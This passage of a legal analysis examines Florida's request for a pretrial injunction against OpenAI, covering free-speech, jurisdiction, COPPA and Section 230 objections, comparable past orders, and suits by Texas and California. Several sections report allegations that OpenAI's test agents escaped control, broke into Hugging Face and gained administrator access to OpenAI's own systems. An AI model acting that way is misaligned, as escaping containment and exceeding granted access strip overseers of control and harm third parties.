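A related rule is that an interim order should be of the same character as the relief the plaintiff could win at trial. The US Supreme Court explained it in *De Beers Consolidated Mines v. United States* (1945), an antitrust case in which the government had obtained a preliminary order freezing foreign diamond companies' American assets. The Court reversed the order because the lawsuit could end only in a ban on future antitrust violations, which had nothing to do with those assets. The decision does not bind Florida's courts on their own procedure, but the *Holland* court similarly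 described a temporary injunction as a way to hold things in place while a party seeks a permanent one. Florida's complaint does not ask for a permanent limit on developing models. The state could amend it to add one, and courts usually allow amendments this early, but the new request would still need a count to support it.

A narrower order would have a much better chance. The judge could bar OpenAI from offering any new model to people in Florida until the company completes listed safety tests and an independent expert checks the results. That would match the first count's allegation about inadequate testing, and offering a model is plainly trade or commerce. It would also fit section 501.207, which makes an injunction effective throughout Florida unless the order provides otherwise. OpenAI could meanwhile train the model and sell it in other states. The order would not stop an agent from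 escaping during training, but Florida's consumer protection law probably can't reach much further.

### The bond and an appeal

Someone who wins a temporary injunction normally has to post a bond to compensate the other side if the injunction turns out to have been wrong. The bond for a halt on development could be very large, since OpenAI could lose many customers during a long delay. But when the state is the plaintiff, Rule 1.610(b) lets the judge reduce or waive the bond after considering the public interest. Florida would almost certainly ask for a waiver. If it got one and later lost the case, OpenAI would have trouble recovering its losses, which is another reason for a judge to be careful about a broad order.

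Florida's appellate rules let the losing side appeal an order granting or refusing an injunction within 30 days, without waiting for the trial. The appeal would go to the Sixth District Court of Appeal in Lakeland, which covers Highlands County. Its judges would defer to the trial judge's findings of fact but decide questions of law afresh, including whether FDUTPA covers the development of a model.

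An appeal by OpenAI would not suspend the injunction. The company would first have to ask the trial judge for a stay, and could ask the Sixth District Court of Appeal if the judge refused. It could also ask the trial judge at any time to dissolve or change the order, and if it requested a hearing, the rules would require one within five days. After the Sixth District ruled, the Florida Supreme Court could take the case only on limited grounds, such as a conflict between appeal courts or a question the Sixth District certified as being of great public importance.

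If the judge refused the injunction, Florida could appeal or continue toward trial. It could also file a new motion if it found better evidence, for instance in internal documents that OpenAI had to hand over during the lawsuit.

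## Constitutional and federal objections

An injunction that met Florida's test could still be unlawful, because state judges must obey the US Constitution and valid federal statutes. By early December 2026, OpenAI had not publicly answered the motion on these grounds, but it had made some of the likely arguments, in this lawsuit or others.

| Objection | Where OpenAI has raised it | Requested orders it threatens most |
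|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Federal lawsuits over the FSU shooting | Minors, human-like manner, long conversations |
| Florida's reach into other states | Nowhere publicly, though it made a related argument about a Canadian shooting | New models |
| COPPA | This lawsuit, as a reason to move it to federal court | Children's data |
| Section 230, which shields online services from liability for other people's content | Reportedly the Raine suicide case | None very seriously |
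| Federal policy against state AI rules | Nowhere publicly | New models |

### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

The First Amendment limits courts as well as legislatures. OpenAI's free speech defense in the shooting suits works only if ChatGPT's answers are speech and a court may not punish or forbid speech merely because someone might act on it.

In *Garcia*, the Orlando case over a teenager's suicide, Character Technologies' lawyer cited Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and compared the case to dismissed suits about music, films and video games, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal. The company also likened its chatbots to the computer-controlled characters in a game, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

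*Garcia* helps Florida less than its result suggests. Judge Anne Conway let the suit proceed in May 2025, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. But she left the question for later in the case, and the parties settled before she answered it, according to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment*. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive what the chatbots produce, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death*.

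Outside groups disagreed about whether courts should treat a model's output as expression. The University of Colorado's technology law clinic, TLPC, argued that the output lacks human intent because the model generates text by statistical methods, and that copyright law already denies protection to work no human created. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, replied in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that people use AI to communicate and find information. It wanted courts to treat the output like expression made with any other tool.

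The free speech group has the stronger precedent on users' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist literature mailed from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, without considering whether the foreign senders had any. By the same reasoning, a Floridian's right to read ChatGPT's answer need not depend on whether ChatGPT meant anything by it.

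The First Amendment would still not protect some answers, such as knowing help with a particular crime. But many questions are hard to classify. *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that someone afraid of school shootings could easily ask what would happen after one at FSU. If a court held OpenAI liable for answering, the company might refuse to answer frightened students too.

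That concern matters more to the families' claims for damages than to Florida's motion, which would not limit what ChatGPT tells adults about shootings. The families' cases may produce the first clear ruling on AI speech. *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* (Miller, 2026) made the same point about lawsuits over the February 2026 killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

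### Whether training a model is speech

Even if ChatGPT's answers are speech, training a model may not be. OpenAI could argue that a ban on building a model also restricts the text it would later produce. It could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, though neither is speech. It could also cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

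A better argument for OpenAI is that its staff make editorial choices when they select training material and decide how a model should treat controversial subjects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court recognized that selecting and arranging other people's posts can be expression. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, had blocked most of Florida's law on that basis. The justices sent the Florida and Texas cases back for a fuller analysis.

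Florida can answer with Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in the same case, in which she suggested that when a company hands decisions to AI, the link to any human's expression may weaken. Conway relied on that concurrence in *Garcia*. In August 2026, a federal judge in California similarly told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*.

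Training probably includes some protected expression, such as teaching a model how to discuss abortion. Much of the rest is engineering, such as teaching a model to operate a spreadsheet or find flaws in a network, and has a weak claim to the protection courts give newspapers. The third-party approval condition would cover both kinds of work.

### Prior restraint or regulation of conduct

OpenAI wants the judge to treat the condition as a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it happens. US courts rarely allow such orders. In the leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), Minnesota had used a nuisance law to shut down a newspaper that accused officials of corruption. The Supreme Court held that the state could punish libel afterward but could not silence the paper in advance.

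Florida's best reply comes from another nuisance case, *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which New York sought to close an adult bookstore over prostitution on the premises. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar the closure, because the state was acting against the prostitution and would have closed any other business for the same reason. Breaking into Hugging Face was not speech either, so Florida can argue that it is regulating dangerous conduct at a company that also produces text.

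The outcome would depend largely on the judge's reasons. An order based on the agents' intrusions would resemble *Arcara*, while one based on ChatGPT's conversations with suicidal teenagers would look much more like an attempt to control speech. Florida's motion relies on both grounds, and a careful judge would have to separate them.

Even if a court treated the order as a rule about conduct, it would still have to consider any burden on speech. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), the Supreme Court reviewed a Florida judge's injunction against abortion protesters. It held that an injunction unrelated to the content of speech must burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. This test is stricter than the usual one for statutes because a judge writing an order for one defendant can target it precisely. A requirement to isolate agents during testing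 would easily pass, but a halt on every new model, regardless of its abilities, probably would not.

If "guardrails" includes filters on what a model may tell people, the approver would be deciding in advance which answers the public could read. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that licensed films, requires such a system to have a short deadline and prompt court review. No published account of the motion mentions a deadline. The judge could avoid most of this problem by limiting the approver to computer security.

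### Minors

The ban on minors raises a more conventional free speech question, because it would keep a large group of people from a service they mostly use lawfully. OpenAI's main precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court said states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed."

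Florida can cite two more recent decisions. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. Adults have a right to see that material, but the Court treated the burden of proving one's age as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny, a test that laws often survive. The plaintiff, the adult-industry trade group Free Speech Coalition, had challenged a similar Florida requirement earlier that year. Its *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) objected to the burden on websites and "countless others who use the internet," an objection that *Paxton* badly weakened.

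*Paxton* supports age checks more than it supports the ban. The Texas law in that case kept children from sexual material they had no constitutional right to see. ChatGPT also helps children with algebra and French, and a state cannot treat all its answers as harmful just because some are.

The second decision concerns Florida's 2024 social media law, which a federal judge in Tallahassee blocked in June 2025. In November, a divided Eleventh Circuit panel let Florida enforce the law while the appeal continued. The majority thought it was probably constitutional because it applies to platforms with features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay, regardless of what users post. Uthmeier was the defendant, so his office knows the argument well.

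He could make a similar case about ChatGPT's memory and its habit of prolonging conversations. The panel's reasoning supports limits on those features for children, and perhaps a consent rule for younger teenagers. It would be a considerable stretch to cover 17-year-olds with their parents' permission, whom the social media law leaves alone. The panel was also reviewing a statute, while the Highlands County judge would have to apply *Madsen*'s stricter test. (Eleventh Circuit decisions do not bind Florida's state courts, though they carry weight there.)

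### Safety claims and first-person language

Florida has a much stronger case on advertising. Under *Central Hudson Gas v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a state may ban a deceptive claim without showing that the ban is narrow. If an advertisement is only potentially misleading, *In re R.M.J.* (1982) calls for a less restrictive remedy, such as a disclaimer, where one would work. An order against "falsely advertising" fits these rules, but Uthmeier's version, which omits "falsely," does not.

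The main difficulty is that Florida wants its order before trial. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld an order against job advertisements sorted by sex, noting that the order had not taken effect before the courts finally decided that the First Amendment did not protect the advertisements. Florida's timing gives the judge another reason to rule on each claim separately.

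OpenAI's statements about AI safety in general deserve more protection than its advertisements, because they contribute to a public debate. The two are hard to tell apart when a company defends its own product. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court treated Nike's public statements about its factories as commercial speech. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding that question. A safety report on ChatGPT could lead to the same argument.

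A ban on first-person language would be among the hardest of Florida's demands to defend. It would regulate the product itself, not advertising for it. "Stop pretending it's human," Uthmeier said in the video that Stan quotes. Florida's theory is that "I" deceives people, but a ban would also affect role-play, fiction and language practice, where nobody is deceived. A notice that the user is talking to a machine would address the deception without changing the chatbot's wording. Courts have accepted compulsory factual notices in advertising since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), and there is at least a reasonable argument for requiring one in a chatbot.

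### Restraining development in other states

Even if it conceded the speech issues, OpenAI could object that a Florida court should not supervise research in California. The first part of that objection concerns personal jurisdiction, a court's authority over a particular defendant. OpenAI's home states are Delaware and California, so a Florida court can hear only claims against it that arise from or relate to its activities in Florida.

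The claims about ChatGPT are easy to connect to Florida, where OpenAI has millions of users. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court let accident victims sue Ford in states where it advertised and sold cars, even though it had sold the cars involved in the accidents elsewhere. But courts examine jurisdiction claim by claim. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the Court refused to let people from other states sue a drug company in California over pills they had neither bought nor taken there. OpenAI can argue that the same reasoning applies to claims about the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack has no known connection to Florida.

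Altman has a separate defense based on personal jurisdiction. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), the Florida Supreme Court held that a chief executive's work for his company outside Florida did not by itself expose him to a lawsuit in the state. The rule has an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct, but Florida left Altman out of its fraud count, so it would have to argue under its other counts that he knowingly took part in deceiving Floridians. No outlet has reported that he or OpenAI has contested jurisdiction, and under Florida's rules a defendant who does not raise the objection at the start waives it.

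If the court has authority over OpenAI, its orders may reach conduct outside Florida. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch Co.* (1952), the Supreme Court let a federal court in Texas restrain an American from selling counterfeit watches in Mexico. An order would also depend on whether Florida law may govern the conduct. The Supreme Court warned in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that a state may not punish a company in order to change lawful conduct in other states. California lets OpenAI train models without anyone's approval, and its 2025 law on advanced AI requires the company to publish its safety plans and report serious incidents.

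A similar argument rests on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce without Congress's permission. Florida's leading authority is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, though nearly all the farms were in other states. Pork producers asked the Supreme Court to strike down the law because it effectively controlled farming elsewhere. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with such effects, and the Court upheld the ban.

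The California law in *Ross* applied only to pork sold in California. An Iowa farmer could still use small pens and sell the meat in Texas. Under most reported wordings, Florida's condition would forbid OpenAI to build a model in California even if the company never offered it to anyone in Florida. The *Ross* majority distinguished California's law from laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. OpenAI has a connection to Florida, so that distinction doesn't settle the matter, but Florida would still have to extend *Ross* considerably. An order against offering untested models in Florida would closely resemble the pork law and would probably survive.

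OpenAI's arguments about the Tumbler Ridge shooting could help either side. Victims and their families sued in California, alleging that OpenAI should have warned the police about the shooter's chats. OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the cases, arguing that British Columbia's interest "far outweighs California's generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Florida can quote this to defend orders about children in Florida, since under OpenAI's reasoning the place of the harm matters more than the location of its offices.

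The same reasoning favors OpenAI on new models, because no known victim of an AI agent is in Florida. OpenAI also complained that a California court could not compel witnesses to provide much of the Canadian evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). A Highlands County judge would have similar trouble getting testimony from engineers in San Francisco.

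### COPPA and Section 230

OpenAI failed to get the case into federal court by invoking COPPA, but it can still argue that the act preempts Florida's claim about children's data. COPPA forbids states to impose liability that is "inconsistent" with its treatment of the same activities. It also lets state attorneys general enforce it in federal court after notifying the Federal Trade Commission, so OpenAI could argue that Florida is avoiding the procedure Congress set.

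In *Jones v. Google* (2023), the leading authority, a federal appeals court in California held that COPPA does not preempt state claims over conduct that COPPA itself forbids, because a state rule that parallels the federal one is not inconsistent with it. That reasoning covers Florida's request for parental consent before collecting data from children under 13. OpenAI would have a stronger preemption argument against any of the "other safeguards" that went further than the federal rules, especially if the order banned collection even when parents had agreed.

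Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is less promising for OpenAI. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state law. The Florida Supreme Court applied it broadly in *Doe v. America Online* (2001), rejecting a mother's negligence claim over a user's chat room messages. OpenAI would have to show that ChatGPT's answers come from others, such as the writers of its training data or the user who typed the question.

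Section 230 probably does not protect OpenAI for sentences ChatGPT composes, because the statute denies protection to anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content. During arguments in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would not be protected, but the Court never decided the point. OpenAI might have a stronger claim to protection where ChatGPT merely quotes a web page.

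Courts have also shown some willingness to hold companies responsible for what their models write. In July 2026 a court ordered Google to defend a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), though Google may still win the case.

The free speech defense makes a Section 230 defense even harder to argue, because OpenAI would be telling the judge that ChatGPT's answers are both OpenAI's own expression and somebody else's information. Lawyers may plead inconsistent defenses, but a judge will notice the contradiction. In any case, Section 230 has little to do with OpenAI's advertisements, data collection or model training, none of which involves publishing other people's content.

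### Washington and Tallahassee

President Donald Trump has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states, and asked for a proposed national law to preempt conflicting state rules.

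The president's order gives OpenAI very little support in court. A president cannot displace state law without authority from the Constitution or Congress, and the order mostly directs federal officials. It also targets state AI laws, while Florida is relying on consumer protection and common law that apply to every business. Under the order, the proposed national law should leave state child safety protections in place, which would favor several of Florida's demands. But a court-imposed approval system for new models is much closer to what the order was meant to prevent.

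Congress could preempt that kind of system but has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Congress does not appear to have passed a general preemption law by early December 2026, and the audit bill that OpenAI partly supports was still a proposal. Another proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would strengthen suits like Florida's. The bill, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

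Trump's position softened somewhat in fall 2026. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax," the Associated Press reported. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation." A court-ordered halt at one of the country's leading AI companies would be hard to reconcile with either November remark.

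In *Florida is now OpenAI's biggest problem in red America*, Atterbury and Leonard (2026) reported in June that Governor Ron DeSantis and Uthmeier were leading a stronger push to regulate AI than in any other Republican state, using legislation, lawsuits and campaign messages. When Trump was preparing his order in December 2025, DeSantis correctly objected that an executive order could not preempt a state legislature, though Congress could.

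Florida and the Trump administration largely agree on protecting children, but they disagree sharply about who should control the development of advanced models. Federal law lets the Justice Department send lawyers to argue for the government's interests in a state court, so the administration could oppose the third-party approval condition in Highlands County without suing Florida. That would put the department on OpenAI's side against a Republican attorney general in a case about children and suicide. No outlet has reported such a filing.

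## How far the request departs from earlier orders

A judge will grant an unusual order more readily if another court has granted a similar one. Five features make Florida's third-party approval condition unusual:

1. It would stop OpenAI from developing models, not only from selling them.
2. OpenAI could resume only with an outsider's approval.
3. It would take effect before trial.
4. It would bind one company and its chief executive, leaving competitors free.
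5. It would rest on general law. None of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's Office's complaint relies on a statute written for AI.

Courts and regulators have issued orders with each of these features, but orders that combine several are much rarer. The orders closest to Florida's request come from genetics and drug manufacturing.

### The frost bacteria trial

In 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, approved a field trial in which University of California scientists would spray potato plants with bacteria engineered to lack a gene that helps frost form. It would have been one of the first deliberate releases of genetically engineered organisms. The Foundation on Economic Trends, run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued to stop it under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study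 the environmental effects of major decisions in advance.

In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), Judge John Sirica granted a preliminary injunction that stopped the potato trial and barred the NIH from approving any other release of engineered organisms. In 1985 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the injunction against the potato trial but threw out the broader ban. The NIH had barely considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the field, so the trial had to wait for a proper assessment, but the court saw no good reason to stop every other experiment. The scientists ran the trial in 1987.

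Florida could argue that *Heckler* has all five features. The order stopped research before anyone had a product to sell, made the scientists wait for an outside review, and came before trial. It was based on a general environmental statute, and after the appeal it covered a single research project.

But the NIH already had to review such experiments, and the courts only made it review them properly. No agency has a duty to approve OpenAI's models, so the Highlands County judge would have to create the review as well as order OpenAI to wait for it. The appeal ruling also supports a narrow order. It allowed a halt to one experiment because of an identified flaw in its review, but rejected a halt to the whole category, which is closer to what Florida wants.

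### The Large Hadron Collider

The best-known attempt to stop research for fear it would end the world failed. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to delay the start of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, until scientists had done more safety studies. They feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They sued CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, and the US Department of Energy, which had helped pay for it. Like Rifkin's group, they relied on NEPA.

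CERN switched the collider on that September, while the case was pending. About two weeks later, Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the suit because the American contribution was too small to make the collider a major federal action under NEPA. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because Wagner had not shown a credible threat of harm. It added that an American environmental study would not have prevented a disaster, since the US government did not control the collider.

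OpenAI could cite the collider case to counter Florida's extinction argument, because the appeals court gave no weight to a catastrophe that the plaintiff could not show was a real possibility. But Florida has much better evidence than that plaintiff did. Physicists had reviewed the collider's safety and found no danger, whereas Florida can cite Christiano's warning and the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI also controls the work that Florida wants stopped, though not the work of its rivals.

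### Drug factories that needed an expert's certificate

The most useful model for an approval process comes from the Food and Drug Administration. When a drug maker repeatedly breaks manufacturing rules, the government can ask a court to close its production lines until an independent expert certifies that the company has fixed the problems.

Ranbaxy Laboratories, an Indian maker of generic drugs, accepted such an order in January 2012, after FDA inspectors found poor manufacturing practices and false test data at its plants. The order barred Ranbaxy from making drugs for the US market at several factories, three of them in India, until it complied with the rules. Production could resume only after an outside expert had inspected the plants and audited the company's data, and the FDA had then agreed in writing. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges, and the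 company paid $500 million in fines and settlements. The FDA extended the order to two more Indian plants in 2013 and 2014.

This shows that a court can make outside approval work as a condition of doing business, even for factories abroad. But the FDA's expert compared each factory with detailed, published rules on matters such as cleaning equipment and keeping records. An expert appointed by the Florida court to approve "safety guardrails" would have no comparable rulebook. The government's authority also came from a drug statute, and the order stopped Ranbaxy from producing medicines for sale, not from researching new ones.

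Ranbaxy had also agreed to a consent decree, an order whose terms the parties negotiate and a judge signs. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a consent decree can go further than a judge could have gone after a trial. OpenAI has not agreed to any terms, so Florida can use the Ranbaxy decree as a model for its request, but the decree doesn't show that a judge could impose similar terms without OpenAI's consent.

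### Italy's limit on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first Western regulator to restrict ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy while it investigated. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models, had not told people about the collection and did not check users' ages. The order took effect at once, before the Garante had heard OpenAI's side, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

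The Garante then published conditions for lifting the order, including a clearer privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data and an age check for users. OpenAI met enough of them to bring ChatGPT back on 28 April, about four weeks after the block, and had longer to develop a full age verification system. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal.

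Italy acted before a final decision, against one company, under a general privacy law, and OpenAI needed the regulator's consent to return. These similarities make Italy a fair precedent for Florida's demands about minors and data, but a poor one for its demand about new models, because OpenAI kept developing models in the United States throughout the ban. Italy also listed the conditions OpenAI had to meet, which may explain why the dispute was over in a month.

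### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

Under FDUTPA, Florida courts must give "great weight" to how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and federal courts interpret the similar federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC's orders against AI products, two of which went well beyond fines, are therefore more relevant than most foreign or scientific cases.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company switched on facial recognition by default for most users after suggesting that it would ask first, and that it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete the photos and the facial recognition models it had built with them, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. In 2022 the FTC obtained similar deletions from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app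 that had collected children's data without their parents' consent.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. A settlement announced in December 2023 barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms derived from them.

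These orders help Florida because they show that a general consumer protection law can be used to make a company delete a model or stop using a technology. But Everalbum could still build new models with photos it had permission to use, and the Rite Aid order applied to a retailer that used facial recognition, not its developers. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on how far the FTC's authority extended.

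The children's case suggests a remedy that Florida apparently did not request. If the state proved that OpenAI had trained models on data it took unlawfully from children under 13, it could ask the judge to order the company to delete those models or retrain them without the data. The order would be severe because it is hard to separate one group's data from a large language model, but it would address the alleged wrong more directly than a ban on all new models.

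### Earlier attempts to stop AI development

Others had asked a court to freeze OpenAI's work before Florida did. In *P.M. v. OpenAI*, a proposed class action from June 2023, 16 people accused OpenAI and its investor Microsoft of taking personal data from the internet without permission. They asked for a temporary freeze on commercial access to the companies' AI products and on the products' commercial development until the companies met a list of conditions. One condition was an independent "AI Council" that would approve uses of the products before their release.

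That closely resembles Florida's condition, three years earlier. The plaintiffs dropped the case in September 2023, before any judge had considered the freeze. In May 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the complaint in a very similar class action, *Cousart v. OpenAI*, but allowed the plaintiffs to file a better one. He reminded them that they were in a court of law, not a town hall meeting, and objected that their long complaint was full of general warnings about AI that had little to do with the legal claims. OpenAI could make the same objection to the extinction passages in Florida's motion.

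Other plaintiffs have tried to restrict training before trial, but only on particular data. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers asked a federal court in California to stop Anthropic from using their song lyrics to train future models. Anthropic agreed to keep filters that prevent its chatbot from reproducing lyrics, but it opposed the limit on training. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to impose that limit because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm and had not settled which songs the order would cover, so Anthropic could not have known how to comply. Florida's request has the same weakness, since the reported wording doesn't make clear which models count as new.

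European attempts to restrict AI training have had mixed results. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the country's High Court for an urgent order against the social network X over its use of Europeans' posts to train the AI model Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of the disputed data, and the case ended in September when X made that commitment permanent. In May 2025 a consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training its AI on Germans' public posts. The court refused, finding after a preliminary review that Meta's plan was probably lawful.

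The Irish case was the closest a government had come to Florida's request. Before any trial, a public authority asked a court to restrict the training of a model, and it got most of what it wanted within days. But X could still train Grok on other data without permission, whereas Florida's condition would apply whatever data OpenAI used.

OpenAI had also faced pretrial requests before 2026. Elon Musk, who helped found the company, asked a federal judge to block its conversion to a for-profit business, and she refused in March 2025. His request concerned OpenAI's corporate structure and would not have stopped it from training models. Later that year, OpenAI opposed an emergency motion in Virginia by Sumi Kim, who had sued OpenAI and eight other defendants, including Google, Anthropic and Stanford University.

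The stalking case that led to a California judge's order in April 2026 began with *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), in which Doe's law firm, Edelson PC, requested a temporary restraining order, a preliminary injunction and faster access to evidence. Doe sued both OpenAI and Altman, as Florida later did. She succeeded in keeping one account locked, which shows that a judge will restrain OpenAI before trial when the danger is specific and the order is narrow.

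### Texas: approval before release

Less than four weeks after Florida filed its motion, Texas made a similar request that is easier to defend. Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and Altman in Collin County on 23 October 2026, seeking temporary and permanent injunctions that would keep minors in Texas off ChatGPT and require OpenAI to get approval for new models.

The Texas lawsuit requests a narrower restriction than Florida does. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), it would forbid OpenAI to release a new model to Texas users unless an independent evaluator, "approved by the Court, has reviewed its safety guardrails and approved its release." OpenAI could still train any model and release it in the other 49 states. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, described the Texas condition as third-party approval of "any new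 models," which could make it sound like Florida's.

Texas also specifies some details that Florida's reported wording leaves open. An evaluator accepted by the court would have to approve both the guardrails and the release. Texas asks for a permanent injunction too, so an early order would temporarily grant the relief it hopes to win at trial. The main gap is that the quoted sentence sets no standard for whether guardrails are good enough.

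The legal basis is mostly familiar. Bot Mutiny reports two counts, under the state's general consumer protection law and the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act, which covers minors' use of online services. Neither law was written for advanced AI models. Texas also wants penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation of the consumer law. Published accounts have not reported a ruling.

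The case also shows a problem with binding only one company. Klibanoff notes that Musk, whose Grok competes with ChatGPT, was helping to fund Paxton's campaign for the US Senate, and that Texas had taken no action against him over Grok. OpenAI could therefore argue that a court should not delay its products while a rival sells its own unchecked, though this would not make the claims about ChatGPT wrong.

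### California: a case about development itself

California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 comes closest to Florida's in the danger it describes. Florida sued over ChatGPT and later added the rogue agents to its argument, while California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, based his whole case on them. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing advanced AI models" without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It argues that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections while training and testing its models, but includes them in the versions it sells. On that theory, the development itself is the wrongful act, so the state does not need to connect it to a product.

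California adds some evidence that Florida did not have. It says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California's lawyers also say that agents gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. They dismiss talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and call the Hugging Face attack the foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. This argument is more conventional than Florida's appeal to human extinction, although California also quotes a warning about an irreversible loss of control.

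The remedies California wants are less clear than its accusation. According to Xinhua, the state seeks orders to stop the unlawful practices and end the public nuisance, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, and the surrender of profits. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, likewise reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices. Neither account mentions a halt on new models, outside approval or a request for an order before trial.

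An order to end the nuisance could still restrict development. A judge who agreed with California might forbid OpenAI from testing models with advanced hacking skills unless it isolated them from the internet and monitored them constantly. OpenAI would have to postpone some work until it had built better sandboxes, but it would not need anyone's permission to train a model.

California could also get such an order more easily than Florida. OpenAI has its headquarters there, so the objections to Florida's reach into other states would mostly not apply. Like Florida, California relies on general laws, in its case the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute. It sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC but not Altman.

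OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He had given Florida a similar answer. This objection is weaker against an order to run tests safely than against a halt.

### Other states' cases

Eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, sued OpenAI separately on 14 October. Boone says their complaints concern harm to children and the deception of adults, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. Neither Boone's report nor Bot Mutiny's account mentions a limit on new models.

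Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August, before Florida filed its motion. A subpoena demands information, so it could not restrict development, but it could give Alabama evidence for a later suit. California did both, serving a subpoena on 30 September and suing less than seven weeks later.

Of these actions, only Florida's is known to include an explicit request to stop OpenAI from developing models. Texas would control their release, and California might end up controlling how OpenAI tests them.

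### What state AI laws require

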